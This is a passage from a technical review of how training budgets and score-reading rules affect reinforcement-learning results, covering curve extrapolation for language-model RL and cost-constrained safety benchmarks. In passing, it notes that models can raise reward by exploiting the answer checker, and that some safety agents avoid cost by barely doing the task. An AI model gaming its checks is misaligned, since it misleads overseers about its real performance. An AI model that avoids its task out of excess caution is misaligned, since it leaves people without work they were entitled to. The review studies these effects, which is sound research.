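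It is hard to predict how much this matters. Iradukunda and colleagues compared schedules in which exploration declined over 90% to 99% of the run. With three users, final training rewards were almost identical. With five users, the slowest decline gave the highest reward, and they report a significant difference (p = 0.002). But each schedule had only five seeds, and the average rewards differed by at most 25, with standard deviations of 54 to 62. Differences that small would not be significant with five independent runs per schedule. The test seems to have treated episodes from the same run as independent, so the effect may be due to chance.

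To graph score against training budget, researchers have to train a separate agent for each budget, with a schedule that fits that budget. The learning curve from one long run is not a substitute, because its schedule was set for the full budget. Runs at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the full budget together take only 87.5% as many steps as one full run.

If the learning rate has fallen to zero by the end of a run, extending the run doesn't change the agent, and the flat curve doesn't show whether the agent could still learn. If researchers raise the rate again, the larger updates may temporarily lower the score. A fair extension requires either a new run with a longer schedule or an original run whose schedule didn't depend on the budget.

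### Reading off the final score

After choosing a budget, researchers still have to decide which part of the run to use for the final score. The last evaluation can be noisy or fall in a temporary drop. An average over a longer stretch is steadier, but it underestimates final performance if the agent is still improving.

This bias is larger for slow learners, so it can change a ranking. The table shows four rules applied to the noise-free exponential curves of methods A and B, with a budget of 2.5 million steps, which ends just after the curves cross.

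| Rule | A | B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last evaluation | 0.713 | 0.695 |
| Average over the last 2% of steps | 0.710 | 0.695 |
| Average over the last 20% of steps | 0.675 | 0.692 |
| Average over the whole run | 0.429 | 0.561 |

A wins under the first two rules and B wins under the others. The average over the last 20% understates A's true final score by 0.039 but B's by only 0.003, because B has almost stopped improving.

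Patterson and colleagues recommend an average over the whole run, which they call the return rate, when researchers care about how much reward an agent collects while it learns. Their maze agent had a return rate of 0.827, slightly below its final returns because it took time to learn the route. If someone will use a policy only after training, this early shortfall may be irrelevant.

Song and colleagues average an agent's performance over the last 20% of training steps and present the result as a measure of how efficiently the agent learns from its data. They credit this measure to Machado and colleagues, who instead average over 100 episodes, which can cover much less of training. In a run of 500,000 steps, the last 20% is 100,000 steps, while 100 episodes of 200 steps each cover only 20,000.

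Zhang and colleagues calculated their results from the last 2% of steps, then recalculated them over longer stretches. The table shows the normalised scores of the leading methods, again averaged over the middle half of the results. PAPO is a version of Zhao and colleagues' method, and SPO is another alternative to PPO.

| Part of the run | Atari: ANO | Atari: PAPO | Robots: ANO | Robots: SPO | Robots: PPO |
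|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last 2% | 0.935 | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| Last 10% | 0.914 | 0.919 | 0.941 | 0.931 | 0.908 |
| Last 50% | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.872 |
| Whole run | 0.561 | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.517 | 0.565 |

ANO ranks first on both sets of tasks when only the last 2% of the run is counted. On Atari, PAPO ranks first when the last 10% is counted. On the robot tasks, SPO ranks first over the last half and PPO over the whole run. The ranking therefore changes with the portion of the run counted, although the paper's appendix describes it as unchanged.

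Most differences near the end of training are too small to support any ranking. Over the last 2% of training on Atari, the 95% confidence interval for ANO's lead over PAPO runs from −0.10 to 0.11. Over the whole run, ANO's lead is 0.072, and Zhang and colleagues estimate a probability above 99.9% that ANO is ahead. So the evidence that ANO learns faster than PAPO on Atari is much stronger than the evidence that it performs better at the end.

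A very short stretch of training can contain too few finished episodes. The last 2% of Zhang and colleagues' Atari runs is 120,000 steps, split among 16 parallel copies of the game, so each copy contributes only 7,500 steps. Good agents can play Atlantis indefinitely, so the researchers ended episodes after 27,000 steps. Only four or five such episodes would finish within the last 2% of a run. In ElevatorAction, agents that learned to survive rarely finished an episode, which left gaps in their learning curves.

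The best checkpoint's score is biased upward, the opposite of an average over a long stretch, and a longer budget can increase this bias. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 50%, and researchers test it on 25 new episodes at regular intervals. The best of 20 tests will show a success rate of about 68% on average. If they train the agent four times as long and test it 80 times, the best result rises to about 74%, so the longer budget appears to help even though the agent has not improved.

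This bias also favours methods with more variable scores and researchers who test more often. Even with a new evaluation of the chosen checkpoint, the result reflects both training and checkpoint selection. A fair comparison should therefore give each method the same number of tests and count the test episodes as part of its budget.

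## Fitting curves to predict the end of training in language models

Extending a large language model's training to see whether it has converged can take tens of thousands of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one training processor running for an hour). Fitting a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolating it takes less compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version of this method. The paper's longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 52 days on 80 GPUs.

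### How reinforcement learning continues a model's training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Many developers then train the model to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model answers a question token by token and gets a reward once the answer is complete. In most of the studies below, the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem.

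GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

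Environment steps are an awkward unit here because each token would count as one, and answers vary greatly in length. Researchers usually count optimiser steps instead. In each step, the model answers a batch of questions and the software updates the model's weights. Khatri and colleagues' standard batch has 48 questions with 16 answers each. But the compute needed for a step can change during a run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that steps took more GPU-hours as the answers grew longer. GPU-hours measure compute use more directly, although they also depend on the hardware and on how efficiently the software uses it.

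### The starting model as the floor

A policy that picked tokens at random would score close to zero on a maths test, so the useful baseline is the model's score before reinforcement learning, which can be high. Cheng and colleagues' starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, scored 75.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. After 200 steps of training on maths, it scored 87.4%, so reinforcement learning accounts for only about 12 points of the final score.

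Even if a model improves on its starting point, the gain may have little to do with which answers were rewarded. Researchers can check this with a random-reward control, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) defines as an independent, fair coin flip for every answer. Right and wrong answers are then equally likely to be rewarded, so the rewards carry no information about correctness.

Shao and colleagues (2025) ran such a control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic reward checks, random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. So almost three quarters of the gain required no information about which answers were right. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent maths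 competition.

The review describes three competing explanations:

- GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and this limit may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in computer code.
- The model may have seen the test problems in pretraining. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B.
- Stronger models may benefit more in general, since some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

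*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports the second explanation with a set of calculation problems free from such contamination. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. The studies used different models and settings, so they don't settle which explanation is right. But a curve that rises and then levels off may mostly reflect changes in answer format or recall of familiar problems. A random-reward run of the same length provides a second baseline, and only the gain above it is evidence that the model learned from the correctness of its answers.

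### The sigmoid compute law

Khatri and colleagues describe the score R after C GPU-hours with an S-shaped curve known as a sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R₀ is the starting model's score.
- A is the asymptote, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain from R₀ to A.
- B determines how steep the curve is.

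The ratio of the gain already made to the gain still to come is (C/C_mid)^B, so doubling the compute C multiplies it by 2^B. A smaller C_mid or a larger B can bring the model close to its asymptote sooner, but neither changes the asymptote.

Suppose R₀ is 0.30, A is 0.60, C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.

| GPU-hours | Share of total gain | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 50% | 0.45 |
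| 16,000 | 80% | 0.54 |
| 36,000 | 90% | 0.57 |
| 116,000 | 97% | 0.59 |

The last 0.02 in this table takes 80,000 GPU-hours, more than twice as much as all the training before it. At 36,000 hours the curve would already look flat, because another 4,000 hours would add less than 0.003. With B = 2, the model would come within 0.01 of its asymptote after about 21,500 hours. So even if two runs have the same asymptote and midpoint, one may need over five times as much compute to get close to the asymptote.

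### How far Khatri and colleagues extrapolated

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems and held out another 1,000 for validation. Every 100 steps, the model answered each validation problem 16 times, and the average accuracy gave one point on the curve. After a brief warm-up, the learning rate stayed constant, so a decaying rate cannot explain why the curves flattened.

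The fits usually excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which is about one epoch (one pass through the training problems). The score rises almost in a straight line during this phase, and less stable runs often level off for a while before improving again. In the longest run, the exclusion made little difference. Fits to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 0.645 whether they began at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours.

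The team then continued the runs to see whether they followed the fitted curves. The table's last two columns show the share of the total gain that each run should have made, calculated from the published parameters. Scout is a larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extended to (GPU-hours) | Fitted asymptote | Gain made by end of fit | Gain made by end of run |
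|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion parameters, standard | 8,000 | 16,000 | 0.610 | 90% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters, longest | 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.645 | 93% | 98% |
| Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 0.710 | 90% | 98% |

The extended runs stayed close to the predictions. Khatri and colleagues plot this but give no overall error. However, refitting the curve to all the data from the longest run moved the asymptote only from 0.645 to 0.655. Three independent runs of the standard version gave asymptotes within about 0.015 of each other, so the team treats differences of up to 0.02 as noise.

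These tests are easier than they look from the number of GPU-hours, because each run had already made about 90% of its fitted gain when the extrapolation began. In the longest run, doubling the compute should have added less than 5% of the total gain, or at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. A prediction of no further change would have been almost right. Scout is a somewhat harder case, but its predicted rise is still below 6 points.

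The estimated asymptote also depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, R = A − D/C^B, to the part of the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. This gave an asymptote of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the asymptote to 0.74. The sigmoid fit was much more stable, but its margin of 0.02 covers only differences between runs, not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

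A fitted asymptote depends on the training method as well as the model and the problems. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers raised it from 0.610 to 0.645 but slowed early progress. A run that has reached its asymptote may therefore still improve if researchers change the method. The fits can also help identify methods that perform worse than others on a small budget but would outperform them on a larger one.

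A sigmoid that starts below its asymptote can only rise, so it cannot predict a collapse. Khatri and colleagues' version of GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more answers ran into the length limit. The validation problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stagnated while the validation score was still rising.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the same formula to proving mathematical theorems and measures compute by the number of generated answers. The fitted asymptote varied by 1.1% when the researchers left out parts of the data. They use the fitted value as an additional metric, not as a substitute for long runs, because nobody can observe the true asymptote.

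### Why early data cannot fix the asymptote

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the sigmoid is steepest at C_mid and almost straight on either side of it, then bends towards the asymptote. If the data end before the bend, a low asymptote with an early midpoint can fit them as well as a high asymptote with a late midpoint.

The table compares the earlier example with a second curve that has the same starting score, an asymptote of 0.90, a midpoint of 16,000 GPU-hours and B = 0.8.

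| GPU-hours | Score if A = 0.60 | Score if A = 0.90 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.360 | 0.359 |
| 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| 4,000 | 0.450 | 0.449 |
| 16,000 | 0.540 | 0.600 |
| 36,000 | 0.570 | 0.694 |
| 116,000 | 0.590 | 0.798 |

Between 1,000 and 4,000 hours, the curves differ by less than 0.005. Khatri and colleagues' validation score averages 16,000 answers, so a single point has a standard error of up to 0.004. Using many points would reduce the uncertainty, but only if the sigmoid were exactly right. A fit to the first 4,000 hours could therefore match the data closely without showing whether the model's score will end up at 0.60 or 0.90.

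### Two tests from 2026

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which studies small language models that play chess. They trained the models on human games and then with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The main experiments covered four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters, but only the smallest models trained for long enough to approach a plateau. Determining the asymptote for the larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much compute per run.

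For the ten runs with 20 million parameters, the fitted asymptotes ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. They were higher for models that had become better at predicting moves during pretraining, so the ceiling as well as the floor depended on the starting model. For all four sizes, Shen and colleagues used a log-linear law, which has no asymptote because every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. When they left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from the model's size and amount of pretraining, the typical error was 0.019. The error rose to 0.048 when they left out all runs of the largest size and predicted those. The law can therefore predict scores within a range of compute, but it can't show where learning will end.

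To compare the two laws, Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

Over the first 200 steps, the log-linear and sigmoid laws were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the run on maths alone followed the log-linear law more closely, while the run that also included programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted, so the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. The quality of the early fits did not show which law would be more accurate later. Predictions were more reliable for maths benchmarks and the average score than for programming and planning.

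The fitted asymptotes were less reliable than the short-range predictions. Cheng and colleagues repeated the fits with optimiser steps instead of GPU-hours. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, and the scores are fractions of 1.

| Training | Benchmark | Score at step 200 | Asymptote from GPU-hours | Asymptote from steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | MATH500 | 0.874 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 0.331 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
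| Maths | LiveCodeBench | 0.353 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Maths and code | MATH500 | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Maths and code | AIME 2024 | 0.462 | 0.466 | 0.458 |
| Maths and code | LiveCodeBench | 0.367 | 0.485 | 0.380 |

Three of these fits are especially doubtful. The asymptotes of 1.000 are just the upper limit allowed by the fitting procedure. For the maths run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted midpoint was about 20,000 steps, 100 times as far as the data went. For the other run on the same benchmark, changing the unit of compute moved the asymptote from 0.485 to 0.380. The higher value suggests that the model still had a lot to learn, while the lower one suggests that it had almost finished.

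Cheng and colleagues also use a simplified model of how training shifts probability between problem-solving strategies to show mathematically that both laws are good approximations over a limited range. This helps explain why both fit so well, but it doesn't justify extending either far beyond the data. An estimated asymptote is more credible if the data include a clear bend and the estimate hardly changes when researchers fit a shorter stretch of the data, change the unit of compute or try another formula.

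### Early plateaus in GRPO

In *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026) argue that much of the compute used for GRPO is unnecessary. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training reward rose slowly during the first 10% of steps and sharply during the next 10%, then levelled off. About 70% to 80% of the total improvement came before the plateau.

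They recommend stopping after about 70% to 80% of a single epoch, or using a rule. If r_t is the average reward at step t, training stops when

(r_t − r_(t−k)) / (r_t − r_1) ≤ δ

The rule compares the gain over the last k steps with the total gain so far. It can run during training because, unlike Jia and colleagues' plateau detector, it doesn't need later scores.

In the example with an asymptote of 0.60 and a window of 4,000 GPU-hours, the left-hand side equals (4,000/C)². With δ = 0.01, training stops at 40,000 GPU-hours and a score of 0.573. Stopping there might be a sensible way to save money, but the model would still be 0.027 below its asymptote. The rule stops training when progress has become slow relative to past progress, even if the score is still rising.

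The same distinction applies to Ghosh and colleagues' results, because if 70% to 80% of the improvement comes before the plateau, 20% to 30% comes during it. They also measure reward on training problems, which may not reflect performance on new ones and can rise because a model has learned to exploit the checker. Their advice concerns a single epoch, while Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first epoch from their fits and trained for several more.

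The reward may level off partly because of how GRPO computes advantages. As training goes on, the model solves more problems on every attempt, while it still fails some hard ones every time. Neither kind provides a learning signal. The reward may therefore plateau because the model has little left to learn from the training problems, rather than because it has reached its limit. Khatri and colleagues found that the fitted asymptote rose when they stopped reusing problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time, and also when they left out groups in which all answers had earned the same reward.

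### Prolonged training

Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) in 2025. It is the best-known attempt to train past an early plateau. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. To keep the run stable, they penalised the model for moving too far from a reference policy, reset that policy at intervals and kept the entropy from falling too low. The model improved substantially and rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues' own longest run lasted 7,400 steps.

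*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which a model was restarted from an apparent plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Its accuracy under lenient marking rose from 0.300 to 0.408. Accuracy under strict marking ended at the same level, with 98.3% of answers using the required tags. The further gain therefore did not come from formatting alone, although formatting had improved first. About 86% of the total strengthening of the model's internal features occurred in the first 50 steps. A plateau after those 50 steps would have shown mainly that the model had learned how to present its answers.

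Broadened reinforcement learning, or BroRL, samples more answers to each question instead of only adding training steps. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) combines the two approaches in a model for science and maths. The model first trains on answer format, then goes through a long stage of ordinary training, and finishes with a larger group of answers to each question. Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare correct answer, but they may help less if they leave room for fewer questions. Khatri and colleagues varied the group size from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch size fixed, and found almost no change in the fitted curves.

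A training curve can flatten early and still rise slowly for a long time. In the example with an asymptote of 0.60, the model makes 80% of its gain in the first 16,000 GPU-hours but continues to improve for more than 100,000. A team can decide that the remaining gain isn't worth the cost and stop before the model has converged.

### Whether longer runs add new abilities

Yue and colleagues (2025) started a dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a language model. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, this is

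pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found that the starting models match or exceed the trained ones when k is large. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it was already likely to produce.

For example, suppose a starting model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 0.10 and its pass@256 is almost 1. If the trained model always solves the first problem and never the second, pass@1 rises to 0.50 but pass@256 falls to 0.50.

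One reply is that the runs were too short. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one. The model would need about 63 such groups, on average, to get any positive signal. With one group per problem in each epoch, a run of a few epochs would usually miss such problems, even if longer training could teach the model to solve them reliably. ProRL supports this view, reporting solutions beyond the starting model's abilities after prolonged training.

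But a short run can also increase pass@k. The table shows Cheng and colleagues' results for Qwen3-14B-Base before and after 200 steps of training on maths. BoxNet is a planning task.

| Benchmark | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1024 before | pass@1024 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

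In the same run, coverage rose on two benchmarks and fell on the third, so the run's length alone cannot explain the difference. The AIME results are weak evidence in either direction, because each competition has 30 problems and each pass@1024 score changed by two problems. The increase on BoxNet was 17 of 100 problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that large gains in coverage mostly occur where the starting model rarely succeeds.

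Longer training can also reduce coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that the starting model failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable, which contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning never enables a model to solve new problems. As training continued, however, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which reports on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off while pass@1 continued to climb. Further training like this would make the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. Similarly, in Shen and colleagues' chess models, pass@1 rose with more training, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly.

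The choice of problems may matter more than the number of steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a teacher gives guidance on a few problems at the edge of the model's ability, so that some answers in a group succeed and the group provides a learning signal. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training. On *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of problems that starting models fail even with 1,024 attempts, models trained with reinforcement learning solved only a modest share. Models that had imitated long solutions from a stronger model did much better, although the training set-ups were not directly comparable.

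It is hard to establish by sampling whether an ability is new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 school-level maths problems for which a model's single most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved 23.5% of them with one random sample each and all 29 within 64 samples, so its original failures didn't mean that it lacked the ability. Cheng and colleagues calculate that even 1,024 failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 0.29%. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average would still fail all 1,024 about 36% of the time.

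## Safety scores measured at a fixed training budget

Some benchmarks score an agent on both its return and the harm it does. The two can change at different speeds during training, so an agent may pass a safety test at one training length and fail it at another.

### Maximising return under a cost limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment gives the agent a cost as well as a reward after every step. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot breaks a speed limit or touches an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. If J(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost per episode, the aim is to

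maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is the cost limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, use a limit of 25 for a benchmark of eight tasks with simulated robots. If each step above the speed limit costs 1, the robot may speed for an average of 25 steps per episode.

The formal definition discounts future costs, but Tomilin and colleagues report undiscounted totals, as researchers do with Atari scores. If a cost is spread evenly over 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is about ten times smaller than the undiscounted total, so a limit of 25 is much looser when applied to the discounted sum.

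The limit also applies to the average cost across episodes, so an agent can meet it despite serious violations in some of them. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) trained agents on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of safety tasks. In one task, Point Goal, a small robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The paper's method had an average cost of 18 on this task, which would meet a limit of 25, but 32% of the episodes contained a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56.

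### Why the cost oscillates

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by subtracting a penalty from the return:

J(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

The penalty weight λ determines how much return the agent should give up to avoid one unit of cost. Nobody knows the right weight in advance, so the method adjusts it during training. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the standard procedure, which repeats three steps:

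1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Change the policy to increase the return minus λ times the cost.
3. Set λ to λ + η × (average cost − d), or to zero if the result is negative.

In their experiments, λ starts at 0.001, so the cost has almost no effect on the agent at first. With a learning rate η of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.7 in one update.

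The penalty weight rises while the cost is above the limit of 25, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit. The weight falls, the agent takes more risks, and the cost rises again.

A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose that the cost C changes at a rate of 4(1 − λ) per epoch, where an epoch is one round of the three steps, and that λ changes at a rate of 0.01(C − 25). Starting from a cost of 45 and a weight of 1, both repeat the same cycle about every 31 epochs:

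| Point in the cycle | Cost | Penalty weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start | 45 | 1 |
| One quarter | 25 | 2 |
| Half | 5 | 1 |
| Three quarters | 25 | 0 |
| End | 45 | 1 |

The average cost over a full cycle is exactly 25, but the agent is above the limit half the time. Its cost is 42 after 500 epochs and 9 after 515. Extending the budget by 3% would turn a clear fail into a clear pass, although the policy is no closer to settling. In real runs, the swings may shrink over time, and noise makes them less regular.

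Belouadah and colleagues' method, CSPO, adds a second penalty that grows with the current excess cost and disappears as soon as the policy is back within the limit. Unlike λ, it doesn't need several updates to build up. The penalty is weaker where a small change to the policy has a large effect on the cost, which reduces the risk of overshooting.

A cost limit of zero stops the penalty weight from cycling, but as Wagner and colleagues point out, the weight can then only rise, because the cost is never below the limit. If the starting weight is too large, the agent can remain overcautious however long it trains.

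### Safety through incompetence

An agent may incur little cost because it has hardly learned the task. Suppose an early checkpoint has a return of 2 and a cost of 10, while a later one has a return of 20 and a cost of 40. With a cost limit of 25, the early checkpoint passes and the later one fails, even though the later one incurs 2 units of cost per unit of return and the early one incurs 5.

Which agent is better depends on how someone will use it. If the job requires a total return of 100, the early agent needs 50 episodes and incurs a cost of 500, while the later agent needs 5 episodes and incurs 200. If the number of episodes is fixed, the early agent does less harm. Cost per unit of return can't replace the limit, since an agent with a return of 200 and a cost of 300 has an even better ratio, but its cost is twelve times the limit.

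The same problem affects comparisons between methods. One may have a lower cost only because it has learned less within the budget, so training length can be a confound here too. Wagner and colleagues trained agents for 20 million steps with five seeds per method, and set the cost limit to zero for the existing methods. Some of their results for Point Goal were:

| Method | Return | Cost | Episodes without any violation |
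|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lag | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

PPO-Lag combines PPO with the Lagrangian method, SB-TRPO is Wagner and colleagues' own method, and the others handle the constraint in different ways. Ranking the methods by safety gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by return. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and loses it for moving away, so a robot that never moved would have a return of about zero, which is better than the two safest methods achieved.

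Videos of another task, Car Circle, show an example of such behaviour. The robot should drive around a circle without leaving a permitted area. Agents trained with CPO and C-TRPO moved back and forth near the centre, where they earned little reward and rarely crossed the boundary.

On Hopper Velocity, which adds a speed limit to the one-legged robot's task, C-TRPO and SB-TRPO both avoided violations in almost every episode. Their returns were 4.2 and 860, respectively. Even a return of 860 may not mean the robot hopped, because a robot can earn about 1,000 on the ordinary Hopper task by standing still.

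Wagner and colleagues combine safety and skill in one number, the safe return, which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. This prevents an agent from getting credit for unsafe episodes. But it also raises the score of agents with negative returns, because the zero for an unsafe episode is higher than the negative return of a safe one. On Point Goal, for example, C-TRPO has a return of −2.5 but a safe return of −2.2.

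Tomilin and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a much longer training budget of 500 million steps and ten seeds per method. They tested the methods on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. PPO-Lag stayed within the cost limit in 23 of the 24 combinations, but had the highest return of any safe method in only 2. P3O, which increases its penalty when the agent violates the limit, was safe in 17 and had the highest safe return in 8.

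Passing the test may also be weak evidence that the safety method works, because even ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, finished within the limit in two of the easiest tasks.

### What random and motionless policies cost

A policy without any skill would provide a useful reference point for cost, just as a random policy does for return. Tomilin and colleagues, Belouadah and colleagues and Wagner and colleagues all compare several learning methods, but none of them lists a random or motionless policy among the baselines. For some CRAX tasks, the rules show what standing still would cost:

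- In the Velocity tasks, a robot that stands still never breaks the speed limit, so its cost is zero.
- In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to keep at least two of its feet off the ground. If it stands on all six, it incurs a cost on every step.
- In Reacher Reach, a robot arm has to avoid hazards in its workspace. If it starts over a hazard and stays there, it incurs a cost on every step, but if it starts clear of them, it incurs none.

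Doing nothing is therefore safe in some tasks and not in others. A random policy's cost is harder to predict because it depends on how often random movements lead into hazards and how soon the robot falls, which ends the episode in many tasks. Researchers could measure it by running the random policy for the same 128 episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use to evaluate each trained policy. If a trained agent had a lower cost than the random policy but no higher return, it would have learned only to avoid harm. If it matched the random policy on both measures, it would have learned little about avoiding harm or doing the task.

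### Early progress that stopped in SafeLife

SafeLife, an early benchmark for unwanted side effects, has a published figure for inaction. In *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), an agent moves around a grid of living and dead cells that change according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. It earns points for creating patterns in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward but are easy to destroy.

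To measure side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare what happens after the agent has acted with what would have happened without it. In each case, they simulate 1,000 further states and map how often each location contains a green cell. The side-effect score is the amount of change needed to turn one map into the other, relative to the number of patterns the agent could have affected. A motionless agent scores zero if the grid has no random elements. For patterns that change at random, it scores about 0.1 because the two simulations differ by chance.

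Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO to maximise points, without any incentive to avoid side effects. Within 2 million steps, the agents became competent at creating and removing patterns. Side effects fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, but then stopped falling while performance continued to rise.

The least skilled agents did the most damage, which is the opposite of safety through incompetence. Their random movements and edits disrupted many patterns, so learning to act with purpose made the agents safer at first. Later gains in skill did not make them safer, because the reward gave them no reason to walk around a green pattern if the direct route led through it. Someone who saw only the early part of the curve might have expected longer training to solve the problem.

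Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. With a moderate penalty, the agents still caused considerable side effects. With larger penalties, they tended not to act and never completed their goals. In a task where the agent only had to reach an exit, even mild penalties almost completely prevented it from getting there, without improving its safety score.

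### A longer run under a zero cost limit

SafeLife's agents stopped becoming safer because safety was not part of their objective. Wagner and colleagues' method is designed to reduce cost towards zero throughout training. Before each update, it estimates how far the cost could fall if the policy changed by no more than a set amount. It then requires the update to achieve 75% of that reduction and, within those limits, improves the return.

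Wagner and colleagues tested a longer budget on Point Button, another navigation task, with a run 125% longer than usual. If the usual length was the 20 million steps of the main experiments, this run had 45 million. Both return and cost continued to improve, and they describe the gains as "non-diminishing". A standard run would therefore have ended while the agent was still improving in both task performance and safety.

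This is limited evidence, because the paper presents the result as a plot for a single task and doesn't state the size of the gains. On other tasks, return and cost did not always improve together. On Hopper Velocity, the agents quickly reached a high return, which then declined slowly while the cost improved. Stopping training earlier would have made them look more capable and less safe. On Car Circle, agents whose cost had fallen almost to zero sometimes violated the limit again for a while.

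### Four measures of violation

A single final score cannot show such relapses, so researchers also measure violations over the course of training. If C(t) is the average cost per episode after t steps, d is the cost limit and T is the length of the run, four common measures are:

- **Final cost** is the average cost per episode at the end of training.
- **Cumulative violation** is the average excess over the limit during the run, as a fraction of the limit: (1/(dT)) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt.
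- **Violation frequency** is the share of epochs in which the cost is above the limit. Belouadah and colleagues count only epochs after the first 30% of the budget.
- **Time to recover** is the average number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.

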